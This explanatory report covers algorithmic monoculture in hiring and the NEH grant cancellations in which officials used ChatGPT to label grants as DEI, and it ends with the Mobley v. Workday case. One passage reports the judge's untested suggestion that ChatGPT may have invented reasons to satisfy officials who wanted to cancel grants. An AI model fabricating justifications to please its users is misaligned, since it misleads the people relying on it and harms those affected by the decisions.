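An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, which may decide differently. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, weakens this protection. In the worst case it leads to systemic rejection, where every organisation a person applies to turns them down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites the case of Kyle Behm, from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. After repeated rejections, Behm learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

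Many employers share vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. Rival vendors may also build their tools on the same language model, or on models trained on largely the same text.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

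*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is better than the recruiters it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

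Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of one firm's hire under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's relative probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.

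| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each firm then averages 6.18 points, compared with 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters, because neither firm hires a good candidate whom the algorithm ranks last. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% with two independent recruiters. The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time.

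The effect can be much larger with many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate of their ability is high enough. When firms judge independently, nearly every strong applicant impresses at least one, so the market hires almost only the best people even though each firm's judgment is poor. If the firms all use the same algorithm's estimate, a strong applicant whom it underrates gets no offers. The benefit of independent judgment depends on very large errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that, if such errors are common, independent hiring becomes effectively random.

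In these models of the job market, the number of jobs is fixed, so monoculture changes who is left without a job but doesn't reduce the number of people hired. This is Hedden and Raghavan's main objection to the usual worry about systemic rejection. Even if two firms rank applicants identically, the runner-up for the first job may be at the top of the list for the second once the first firm has hired its top candidate.

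Firms can also limit the damage by choosing their own tools. A firm whose competitors all use one algorithm can gain by finding good people the algorithm overlooks. In one model that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, firms that each act in their own interest get at least half the value of the best possible set of hires. A loss of up to half would still be serious, but they say it is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a similar limit and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that outcomes can improve greatly if firms decide strategically how to use a shared score instead of simply following it, for example by not all pursuing the same few applicants.

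### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues tested these ideas on real job applications, using records from the hiring vendor pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models are narrow classifiers, not language models, and classify applicants by how they play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. To build a classifier for a client, pymetrics compared how at least 50 of the client's current employees played the games with how random people in its database did.

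Each classifier gave applicants a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of a position's applicants scored below 0.5. The researchers could not see the employers' final decisions. They count a score below 0.5 as a rejection because a typical position drew 2,404 applications and an employer was unlikely to look again at people the tool had not recommended.

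Under US guidance, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the gap is also statistically significant. In the pooled data, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8, which matched the company's own earlier analysis.

But pooling results across jobs can hide large differences. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each of two jobs. For one job the tool recommends 400 of the Black applicants and 600 of the White applicants, and for the other it does the reverse. The pooled rates are equal, but each job has an impact ratio of 0.67 for one of the groups. Because people apply for individual jobs and the US guidance concerns individual jobs, Bommasani and colleagues tested every position with at least 30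 applicants who had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Extra recommendations if those positions had treated groups equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 5.3% | 29,320 |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 10.6% | 11,513 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 0.8% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 0.5% | 1,519 |

The percentages are corrected for the number of tests, since some positions would fail by chance alone. Without that correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%. The affected positions were popular: they received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

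These figures could be too low, because about 60% of applicants' records lacked information on race and many positions had too few reports to test. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the tool serves a business need and that no fairer alternative exists. Still, the per-position result is the more useful one for an applicant or a regulator, and it came from a vendor that tried to remove bias from each model. An audit that pools a vendor's clients, a practice that matters for New York's audit law, could miss the problem.

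### Rejected by every employer

Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of the ten. To judge whether that is high, Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to and calculated how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. For example, if three positions reject 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants independently, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of people who apply to all three would be rejected from all three.

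For every number of applications, the share of people rejected from all the positions they applied to was higher than expected from independent decisions. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, compared with about 3% if the decisions had been independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%.

Two employers sometimes used the same model, which guaranteed an applicant the same score from both. The researchers found 42 such models, but few people applied to two employers that shared one. Shared input was probably a more common cause of similar outcomes. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for each new application. Different classifiers that gave similar weight to those results would then produce similar outcomes.

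Hedden and Raghavan reply to critics that monoculture need not shut out the same people year after year, because any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent performance. The pymetrics case weakens this reply, because an applicant's bad result on the games stood for most of a year, whatever they learned in the meantime. Hedden and Raghavan also show that a variety of algorithms can be just as rigid. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, then A and C get the two jobs. If both firms later reverse their rankings, B still has no job.

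Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with a large experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 big American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who failed everywhere they applied was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. Bommasani's team suggests that the extra uniformity in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised algorithmic screening.

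The comparison can't establish that, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which left employers few differences in quality to agree on. Real applicants differ, and independent human recruiters would also tend to reject the weakest ones. The pymetrics data don't measure how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted success at work, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct. The 4% figure is also based on few people, since only 522 applied to exactly ten positions and 84% applied to just one.

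To see whether those people would have done better by applying elsewhere, the researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Because a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, pymetrics could calculate scores for applications that nobody had sent. Each of the 939 got recommendations from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers also tried a more realistic version. They assumed that people judged by the same model have similar interests, and limited each person to models that had judged at least one person with similar interests. This left an average of 145 models per person. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter,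 so a person would need more than 25 to be as sure of getting an interview.

### Ten companies' language models

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied whether language models produce the same pattern. They tested ten small open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, each from a different developer, before and after post-training. Post-training is the stage in which a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and teaches it to follow instructions and give useful answers.

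Each test showed a model a job vacancy and two short profiles from the same occupation, and the model had to pick one person to interview. The researchers varied the name and graduation year on one profile to signal race, gender and age, and repeated each test 20 times, half with the profiles in the opposite order. The tests covered 76 occupations, and each model made 121,600 decisions. The researchers counted a person as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models picked that person less than half the time.

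| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| People systemically rejected | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Demographic group with the lowest rate | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Demographic group with the highest rate | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Variation in choices explained by job title, degree and skills | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation in choices explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Post-training made the models better at matching people to jobs, and it also tripled the share of people whom nearly all the models rejected. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about qualifications. The differences between groups came mainly from age. After post-training, 20.1% of the older versions of the profiles were rejected by nearly all the models, compared with 14.5% of the younger versions.

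All ten post-trained models favoured the younger version, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points, and in eight of them the penalty for age had grown during post-training. The researchers could test the intermediate stages of one model, Olmo 3. Its penalty roughly doubled, from 5 to 10 points, when the developer trained it on example answers. That stage also improved its use of qualifications the most. If developers use similar examples, this could explain why models from different companies share the bias, but results from one model are weak evidence.

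The profiles may have exaggerated the effect of age. They listed a current job title but no work history, so a model could have treated an early graduation date as a sign of a slow career. The overall rate of systemic rejection depends heavily on the format. When the researchers had the models rate one person at a time from 1 to 10, the post-trained models systemically rejected between 47% and 55% of each group, and the rate was again highest for older people.

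### Why better models can reject more people everywhere

Systemic rejection can rise without any model making a mistake. Suppose ten employers are filling similar jobs, and each interviews half of the same pool of applicants. If they choose at random, only about one applicant in a thousand gets no interviews. If they all judge perfectly, they pick the same half, so 50% of applicants get none. Any improvement in accuracy moves the share of applicants without interviews closer to 50%.

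The same applies to Bone and colleagues' forced choices. One of the two people always loses, so models that get better at identifying the stronger profile will more often reject the same person. Ten models choosing independently at random would systemically reject about 1% of people by the study's definition. The rate for models before post-training was not far above that, partly because the vacancy had little effect on their choices. Few employers would use models like that for hiring, so the rise to 17.3% does not show how much worse off applicants are than with human recruiters.

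A high rate of systemic rejection by itself is therefore poor evidence of unfairness. It becomes a problem when the models reject people based on the same irrelevant trait, such as age, or make the same mistakes about who is qualified.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third if wrong answers were random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

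Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a model needs some knowledge to favor the plausible ones.

The researchers found the same pattern in hiring. Twenty models, ranging from small ones such as Mistral-7B to leading models of 2024, rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand and subtracted their ratings from each model's to get its errors. The errors of two models from different companies typically correlated at about 0.65. By the variance formula for averages, even averaging the ratings of an unlimited number of such models would cut the typical error by only a fifth. As with the student essays, part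 of that correlation comes from errors in the human ratings.

### Who gains and who loses in a simulated job market

Kim and colleagues then used the models' ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, under 1% of applicants would get no interviews. If the employers used a mixture of models, about 20% would get none. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people, and the other 75% would get none. Using only the newest models, or only one company's models, gave somewhat worse results than a random mixture, but the differences were small compared with the effect of sharing a single model.

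These figures leave out the replacements employers hire when their first choice goes elsewhere. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so 30 people were hired however the employers chose. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the employers used the same model. The top-ranked applicants received offers from every employer and took the job they most wanted, leaving the other jobs for the next people on the list. Peng and Garg had predicted this. In their theory, everybody who finds work under monoculture gets their first choice.

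Hedden and Raghavan add that several offers might help a candidate negotiate higher pay. But only people the shared model rates highly get this benefit. A good applicant whom it underrates is less likely to find any job, and the average satisfaction of those hired does not include that person.

A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When employers chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. When they all used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. This helps people who lack the time or money to send many applications, but someone with a bad score can no longer overcome it by applying to more employers.

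Among the simulations that used language models, employers got the worst hires with a single randomly chosen model. They got the best with the newest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random mixture did. The test was small, with 30 applicants and 15 employers, and quality was rated by hand, but it suggests that better accuracy can outweigh a loss of variety.

### Would it help to use different models?

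Employers could give some applicants a second chance by using different models. The three models that Xu and colleagues used as judges disagreed on 39% of résumés, so for many applicants the result depends on which model is used. In Kim and colleagues' first simulation, switching from one model to a mixture cut the share of people without interviews from 75% to about 20%.

Not all of those extra interviews are an improvement. Small models tend to make less similar mistakes, but partly because they make more of them. In Kim and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B's ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.46, compared with 0.73 for Amazon's Nova Pro. An employer that chose a weak model for variety would interview some people whom others had overlooked, but would also reject good applicants at random. Scores also mean different things in different models, as Roy and colleagues found, so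 an applicant could pass at one employer and fail at another only because both used a cut-off of 70 with different models.

Using a different model also doesn't protect an employer against a bias that all the models share. Bone and colleagues tested models from ten developers, including American, Chinese and European companies, and every post-trained model preferred younger applicants. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two CVs less often when it came first.

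Collecting different evidence about applicants may help more than switching models. Two models that read the same CV can both miss a skill that the CV describes badly, and all pymetrics classifiers relied on largely the same games. An employer that asked for a short work sample would learn something new about the applicant. None of these studies tested this, but Hedden and Raghavan cite overlapping information as one reason algorithms make correlated errors.

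Hedden and Raghavan propose the opposite remedy: combine many algorithms and have every employer use the average score. In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, this produced better hires than giving each firm its own algorithm, and both did better than one ordinary shared algorithm. But the simulated algorithms made independent errors, whereas Kim and colleagues found that language models' errors are correlated. Combining real models would therefore improve hiring much less, and anyone the combined score underrated would be underrated by every employer. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that employers could build such a system.

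They are more convinced by another objection to monoculture, that nobody finds out how the people a shared algorithm rejects would have done. They simulated 1,000 decision-makers who chose in turn between two options, each picking whichever had done better so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, everyone could abandon it and never find out that it was better. This happened less often when the decision-makers worked in groups that did not see one another's results. A hiring platform can make the same mistake with a type of applicant it has rarely tried.

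An employer could reduce this risk by interviewing a few randomly chosen people from below the cut-off. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of Bommasani's co-authors, favours some randomisation by individual firms because it gives people whom every algorithm rejects a chance of being considered by a human. The employer could also see how some of the people its model had rejected performed, which would supply some of the ground truth that hiring lacks. But most of those interviews would probably go to weaker applicants, and the knowledge gained would mainly benefit other firms and future applicants, so a single firm has little reason to pay for them.

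Systemic rejection is also hard to notice. An employer sees only its own decisions, and an applicant doesn't know which rejections came from the same vendor. Only the vendor holds one person's results across many employers. Bommasani and colleagues could not have counted the people rejected by every employer without the data that pymetrics agreed to share, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

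## What happened when officials used a chatbot to sort grants?

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel, which the recipients learned only after suing. On 7 May 2026, a federal judge ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional. The ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

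### From a spreadsheet to the termination letters

An NEH grant normally passes through a panel of expert reviewers, the agency's staff and an advisory council before the chairperson approves it. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only a couple of cancellations in about two decades, and in those cases the recipients had broken the grant's terms.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed every grant made since January 2021 and rated its connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

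On 12 March, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had previously worked in government, managed grants or reviewed humanities research. Fox gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet description of each grant that staff had rated "not applicable". He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, all in under 120 characters.

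Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications or the reviews by NEH's experts. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged the results with the grants staff had flagged.

The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the list without being told that a chatbot had written the rationales. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then sent the termination letters from an email account outside the agency's official channels, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

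The ruling does not specify which version of ChatGPT Fox used. Any version available in March 2025 is much less capable than the best models of December 2026, but Fox may have used a leading model of the time, so the case is not evidence that a small model did worse than a large one would have.

### How many grants ChatGPT flagged

Several totals from this case are easy to confuse because they count different things. Some come from the ruling and others from the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), one side's brief, which cites the government's own spreadsheets.

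| What the number counts | Grants |
|---|---|
| Biden-era grants on the first list Cavanaugh sent to McDonald | 1,295 |
| Descriptions Fox submitted to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Grants marked as DEI, by ChatGPT or by NEH staff | 1,057 |
| Grants on the final lists to cancel | about 1,477 |
| Biden-era grants kept | about 40 |

The total of 1,057 grants includes those flagged by NEH staff as well as those flagged by ChatGPT. Neither document gives a separate count of ChatGPT's yes answers, but we can estimate it from the other figures. The cancelled and kept grants add up to about 1,517. If all 1,162 grants sent to ChatGPT were in this group, staff had flagged the other 355 or so, and only ChatGPT flagged the remaining 700 or so of the 1,057. It would then have answered yes for about 60% of the grants that staff had considered unrelated to DEI.

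About 420 grants lost their funding even though neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged them. After finishing the DEI list, Fox and Cavanaugh turned to the remaining grants from the Biden years. Cavanaugh testified that they treated these as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. Most of the 40 or so grants that kept their funding were for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

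A no from ChatGPT therefore did little to protect a grant. A grant marked as DEI could not be kept, and one without the mark had only about a one in eleven chance of being kept. If ChatGPT had answered no every time and the 700 additional unmarked grants had survived at the same rate, about 60 more would have kept their funding.

### What counted as DEI

Many of the yes answers don't fit any ordinary meaning of the term. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, on the grounds that it celebrated the culture of the period. It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, because it would help people understand Roman history and law. It flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, and a plan to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts because this would share "valuable cultural heritage".

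In many other cases, the answer depended on who the project was about. One grant would have funded discussions about the service of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT flagged it for recognising their contributions. Another would have funded discussions of war literature among veterans and serving soldiers, with separate forums for people from West Texas. ChatGPT answered no to that one because it "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in more than ethnicity, unlike the CVs in a correspondence experiment, but ChatGPT's explanations suggest that ethnicity made the difference.

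McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to cancel grants and invented some to satisfy them. This is possible but untested. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked whether the work related "at all" to DEI. Almost any work in the humanities relates in some way to culture, identity or access, so the answer was likely to be yes.

ChatGPT also broke the prompt's formatting rules. Its explanation for the plastics project ran to almost 180 characters, well over the limit. American Council of Learned Societies quotes a further instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", but the answers about the West Texas veterans and the plastics project each contain one of them. These mistakes are trivial in themselves, but a few lines of code could have caught them and shown Fox that the model was not following his instructions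 reliably.

### Why the terminations were unlawful

McMahon decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She found the terminations unlawful on three grounds.

First, DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, and no law gives DOGE power over those grants. The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the decision. But Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled McDonald, and he could not explain in testimony why some grants survived and others did not. The government had also told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory, which made it hard to argue that DOGE could cancel grants itself.

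On the second ground, freedom of speech, McMahon held that officials could not withdraw grants because they disliked the views they associated with those grants, or because a previous administration had made the awards. NEH grants support the recipients' own speech, and the law that created the agency requires it to support work on minority and tribal cultures. The government may choose its own message and decide what kinds of activity to fund, but in the Supreme Court cases its lawyers relied on for this, Congress or an authorised official had set the limits on funding.

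The third is equal protection. Before using ChatGPT, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". The American Council of Learned Societies notes that he did not search for equivalent terms such as "white" or "heterosexual". Fox said he later discarded the results, but McMahon still counted the search as evidence that he had classified grants by protected characteristics. Hundreds of ChatGPT's rationales also classified grants this way. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, whose victims were Black, because of the event's effect on Black civil rights. When asked why that made the project DEI, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

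The government said the cancellations promoted merit and reduced waste. McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the grants' merit, and pointed out that a project's connection to a race or religion is not a measure of merit or waste.

### Why ChatGPT's answers were the government's own

The government's lawyers argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to pull relevant context from the descriptions and inform the rationales. McMahon took this as an attempt to blame the chatbot for the discrimination, and rejected it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the test that each grant had to pass, and then adopted the answers. The government could not name a case in which Fox had read one of ChatGPT's DEI rationales, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

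Under the broad principle she states, AI-generated classifications count as the government's own for constitutional purposes when it adopts them as part of its official actions. This applies regardless of how well the officials understood the model, so ignorance of how ChatGPT defined DEI was no defence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant, and the case did not address the liability of private vendors.

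Human review would not necessarily have made the classifications lawful, because a reviewer who agrees with a discriminatory reason does not protect the applicant. Fox defended several of ChatGPT's answers under oath, which strengthened the case against the government.

McMahon did not bar officials from using a chatbot to sort grants, or rule that using an inaccurate one is unlawful in itself. The plaintiffs had also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasoned explanations for their decisions. She left that claim undecided because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it unclear which court could hear it. The constitutional claims depended on officials having cancelled grants because of ChatGPT's labels, whether or not those labels were correct.

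### What the recipients got back

The ruling declares the terminations void and permanently bars the government from enforcing them. The government must withdraw the letters, tell everyone affected about the ruling and leave the money for these grants available. McMahon certified the case as a class action, so the ruling also covers recipients who never sued.

The ruling does not order the government to pay anyone or decide whether a recipient has a contractual right to the money. The NEH can still end a grant on lawful grounds specific to that grant. A scholar who took a year of unpaid leave for a project in 2025 can't get that year back. According to Middle Tennessee State University's reference article on the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the agency has begun restoring the grants.

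The distinction between reversing a decision and ordering payment comes from a dispute about jurisdiction. The government argued that a claim over a cancelled grant is a contract claim, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order officials to reverse a decision. McMahon kept the case because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution rather than the terms of their grants.

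Appeals courts are still considering this question in other grant cases. Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reports that the court ruled in August against a mass freeze by the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies, but also said that courts cannot force agencies to pay out grants. In October, the government based its appeal over Harvard's research funding mainly on a jurisdictional argument, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026).

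The free speech ground may also be vulnerable. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that appeals judges in another case questioned whether cutting a nonprofit's education grants was viewpoint discrimination at all. But judges' questions at a hearing are weak evidence of how they will rule, and the NEH record is unusually explicit. The finding that DOGE lacked authority does not depend on the speech or equality questions, so it could survive even if higher courts took a narrower view of both.

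### What a stronger model would have changed

Several things went wrong at once in this case, and a better model would have fixed few of them.

People decided what ChatGPT would look for. Fox testified that he used it to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. He asked it only about grants that staff had cleared, so its answers could add grants to the flagged list but not remove any. Even an excellent second reviewer would have lengthened the list under this arrangement, because nobody was looking for grants that staff had flagged by mistake.

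A few sentences were too little to judge a whole project by. A stronger model might have drawn more sensible conclusions from them, but it couldn't have known what the application said. Cost is a poor reason to leave out the applications. If each of the 1,162 applications ran to 20,000 tokens, reading them all would cost about $2 with Claude Haiku 5.5 at December 2026 prices and about $190 with Claude Fable 5.2.

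The category had no definition, so there was no correct answer to check against. Someone could reasonably say that a history of Black newspapers relates to DEI because it concerns an underrepresented group, or that it doesn't because it promotes no policy. A stronger model would probably have applied one meaning more consistently. But that meaning would have come from the model, and no one would have approved it before it was applied to hundreds of people's funding.

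The format made this worse. ChatGPT could not answer "unclear" or ask for the application, and it had to answer yes or no before explaining why. Because a language model writes its answer in order, the explanation could not influence the verdict. In hiring, Roy, Majumdar and Deb found that yes-or-no answers tracked applicants' qualifications less closely than grades or scores did. A current model that reasons before answering would reduce the ordering problem, but it would still have to choose between yes and no.

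Nobody checked ChatGPT's answers for errors, although doing so would have been unusually easy. NEH staff had already answered much the same question for every grant, so each yes from ChatGPT contradicted people who knew the programme. By the estimate above, this happened about 700 times. Reading 50 of these cases would have taken an hour or two and shown that something was badly wrong. McDonald effectively offered to do this check, and when lawyers showed him some of the rationales while he was under oath, he agreed that several made no sense.

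Finally, the recipients could not object. All of them got essentially the same letter, which said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that the matter was too urgent for the usual notification process. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so someone studying Roman law had no way to learn that the reason for the decision was an absurd sentence in a spreadsheet.

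The court nearly missed the use of AI. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. It handed over about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, and these revealed the prompt and the answers. Some messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, were lost. McMahon declined to impose penalties because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to hide evidence.

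A stronger model would therefore have removed many of the ridiculous rationales, but it would not have changed the purpose, the missing definition, the lack of checks or the uninformative letters. It might even have made the decisions harder to challenge. The sentence about Dutch colonial architecture is useful evidence because it is so obviously bad. If an official had asked a better model to justify cancelling the same grant, it would have written a plausible reason.

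### Safer ways to screen proposals

Research funders have also tried using AI before awarding grants, when a mistake can deprive an applicant of a chance of funding but not of money already awarded. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés et al., 2024) describes a pilot by the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity. Its algorithm looked for immature proposals before expert review and suggested removing them, but people made the decision.

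That design puts the human check where an error would harm an applicant most, because a person can overrule the algorithm when it wrongly flags a strong proposal. Weak proposals that the algorithm misses take up some of the reviewers' time, but reviewers can still reject them. DOGE's process had no such check, and neither does an employer that reads only the CVs its model ranks highest. The check works only if the people doing it read the proposal and are free to disagree with the algorithm. A funder could test this by adding some proposals that the algorithm had passed to the flagged pile and seeing whether reviewers reject those too.

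Public funders have been more cautious about chatbots. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Later that year, the US National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. In 2024, UK Research and Innovation told its assessors not to use generative AI in their assessments.

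Confidentiality was a major reason for these rules, because a proposal contains unpublished ideas that a reviewer has no right to share with an outside company. The rules apply to people who assess new applications, so similar rules would not have covered an official from another part of government who was looking for existing grants to cancel, even though that official can do more damage with the same tool.

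DOGE's review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs health care for former members of the US military, had many of the same weaknesses. Roberts, Coleman and Umansky (2025) investigated it for ProPublica in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*. A software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program that used older, inexpensive language models to label contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. The program flagged more than 2,000. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, though that doesn't prove the label was the reason. Lavingia said that nobody should simply follow the program's recommendations.

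The program read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so it could miss the part that explained what the department was buying. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. A stronger model would probably have made fewer mistakes about value, but the department did not need a language model to find these figures, because the government already keeps them in a database.

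## Who answers for the score: the vendor, the employer or the person who signs off?

The officials who cancelled the humanities grants also chose the chatbot, wrote the prompt and adopted its answers, so the judge could easily hold the government responsible. In hiring, different companies usually do these things, and each can say that another is responsible. The model developer sets conditions on use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, forbid customers to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review. The vendor says that its clients decide whom to hire. The client relies on the tool because it can't read every CV, and its recruiter sees only the applicants the tool passed.

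*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California against a vendor, is the leading test of these arguments. Workday sells personnel software, including tools for screening applicants, and says that more than 11,500 organisations use it.

### More than a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations. He says he applied for over 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had much the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

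Mobley sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, then reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. It is a narrow matching tool, not a general chatbot that an employer has prompted to score CVs. Mobley also alleges that Workday's platform uses assessments from pymetrics, whose game-based classifiers Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday says this part of its software only connects employers to other companies' products.

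A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. Someone with a 2% chance of getting each job has about a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but it could have come from a simple rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting everyone without a particular licence, rather than from Workday's AI.

Those objections matter at trial, but not on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case past this stage, but she has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

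### How a vendor can count as an employer

US federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024, in Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses people or software. She rejected Mobley's other argument, that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

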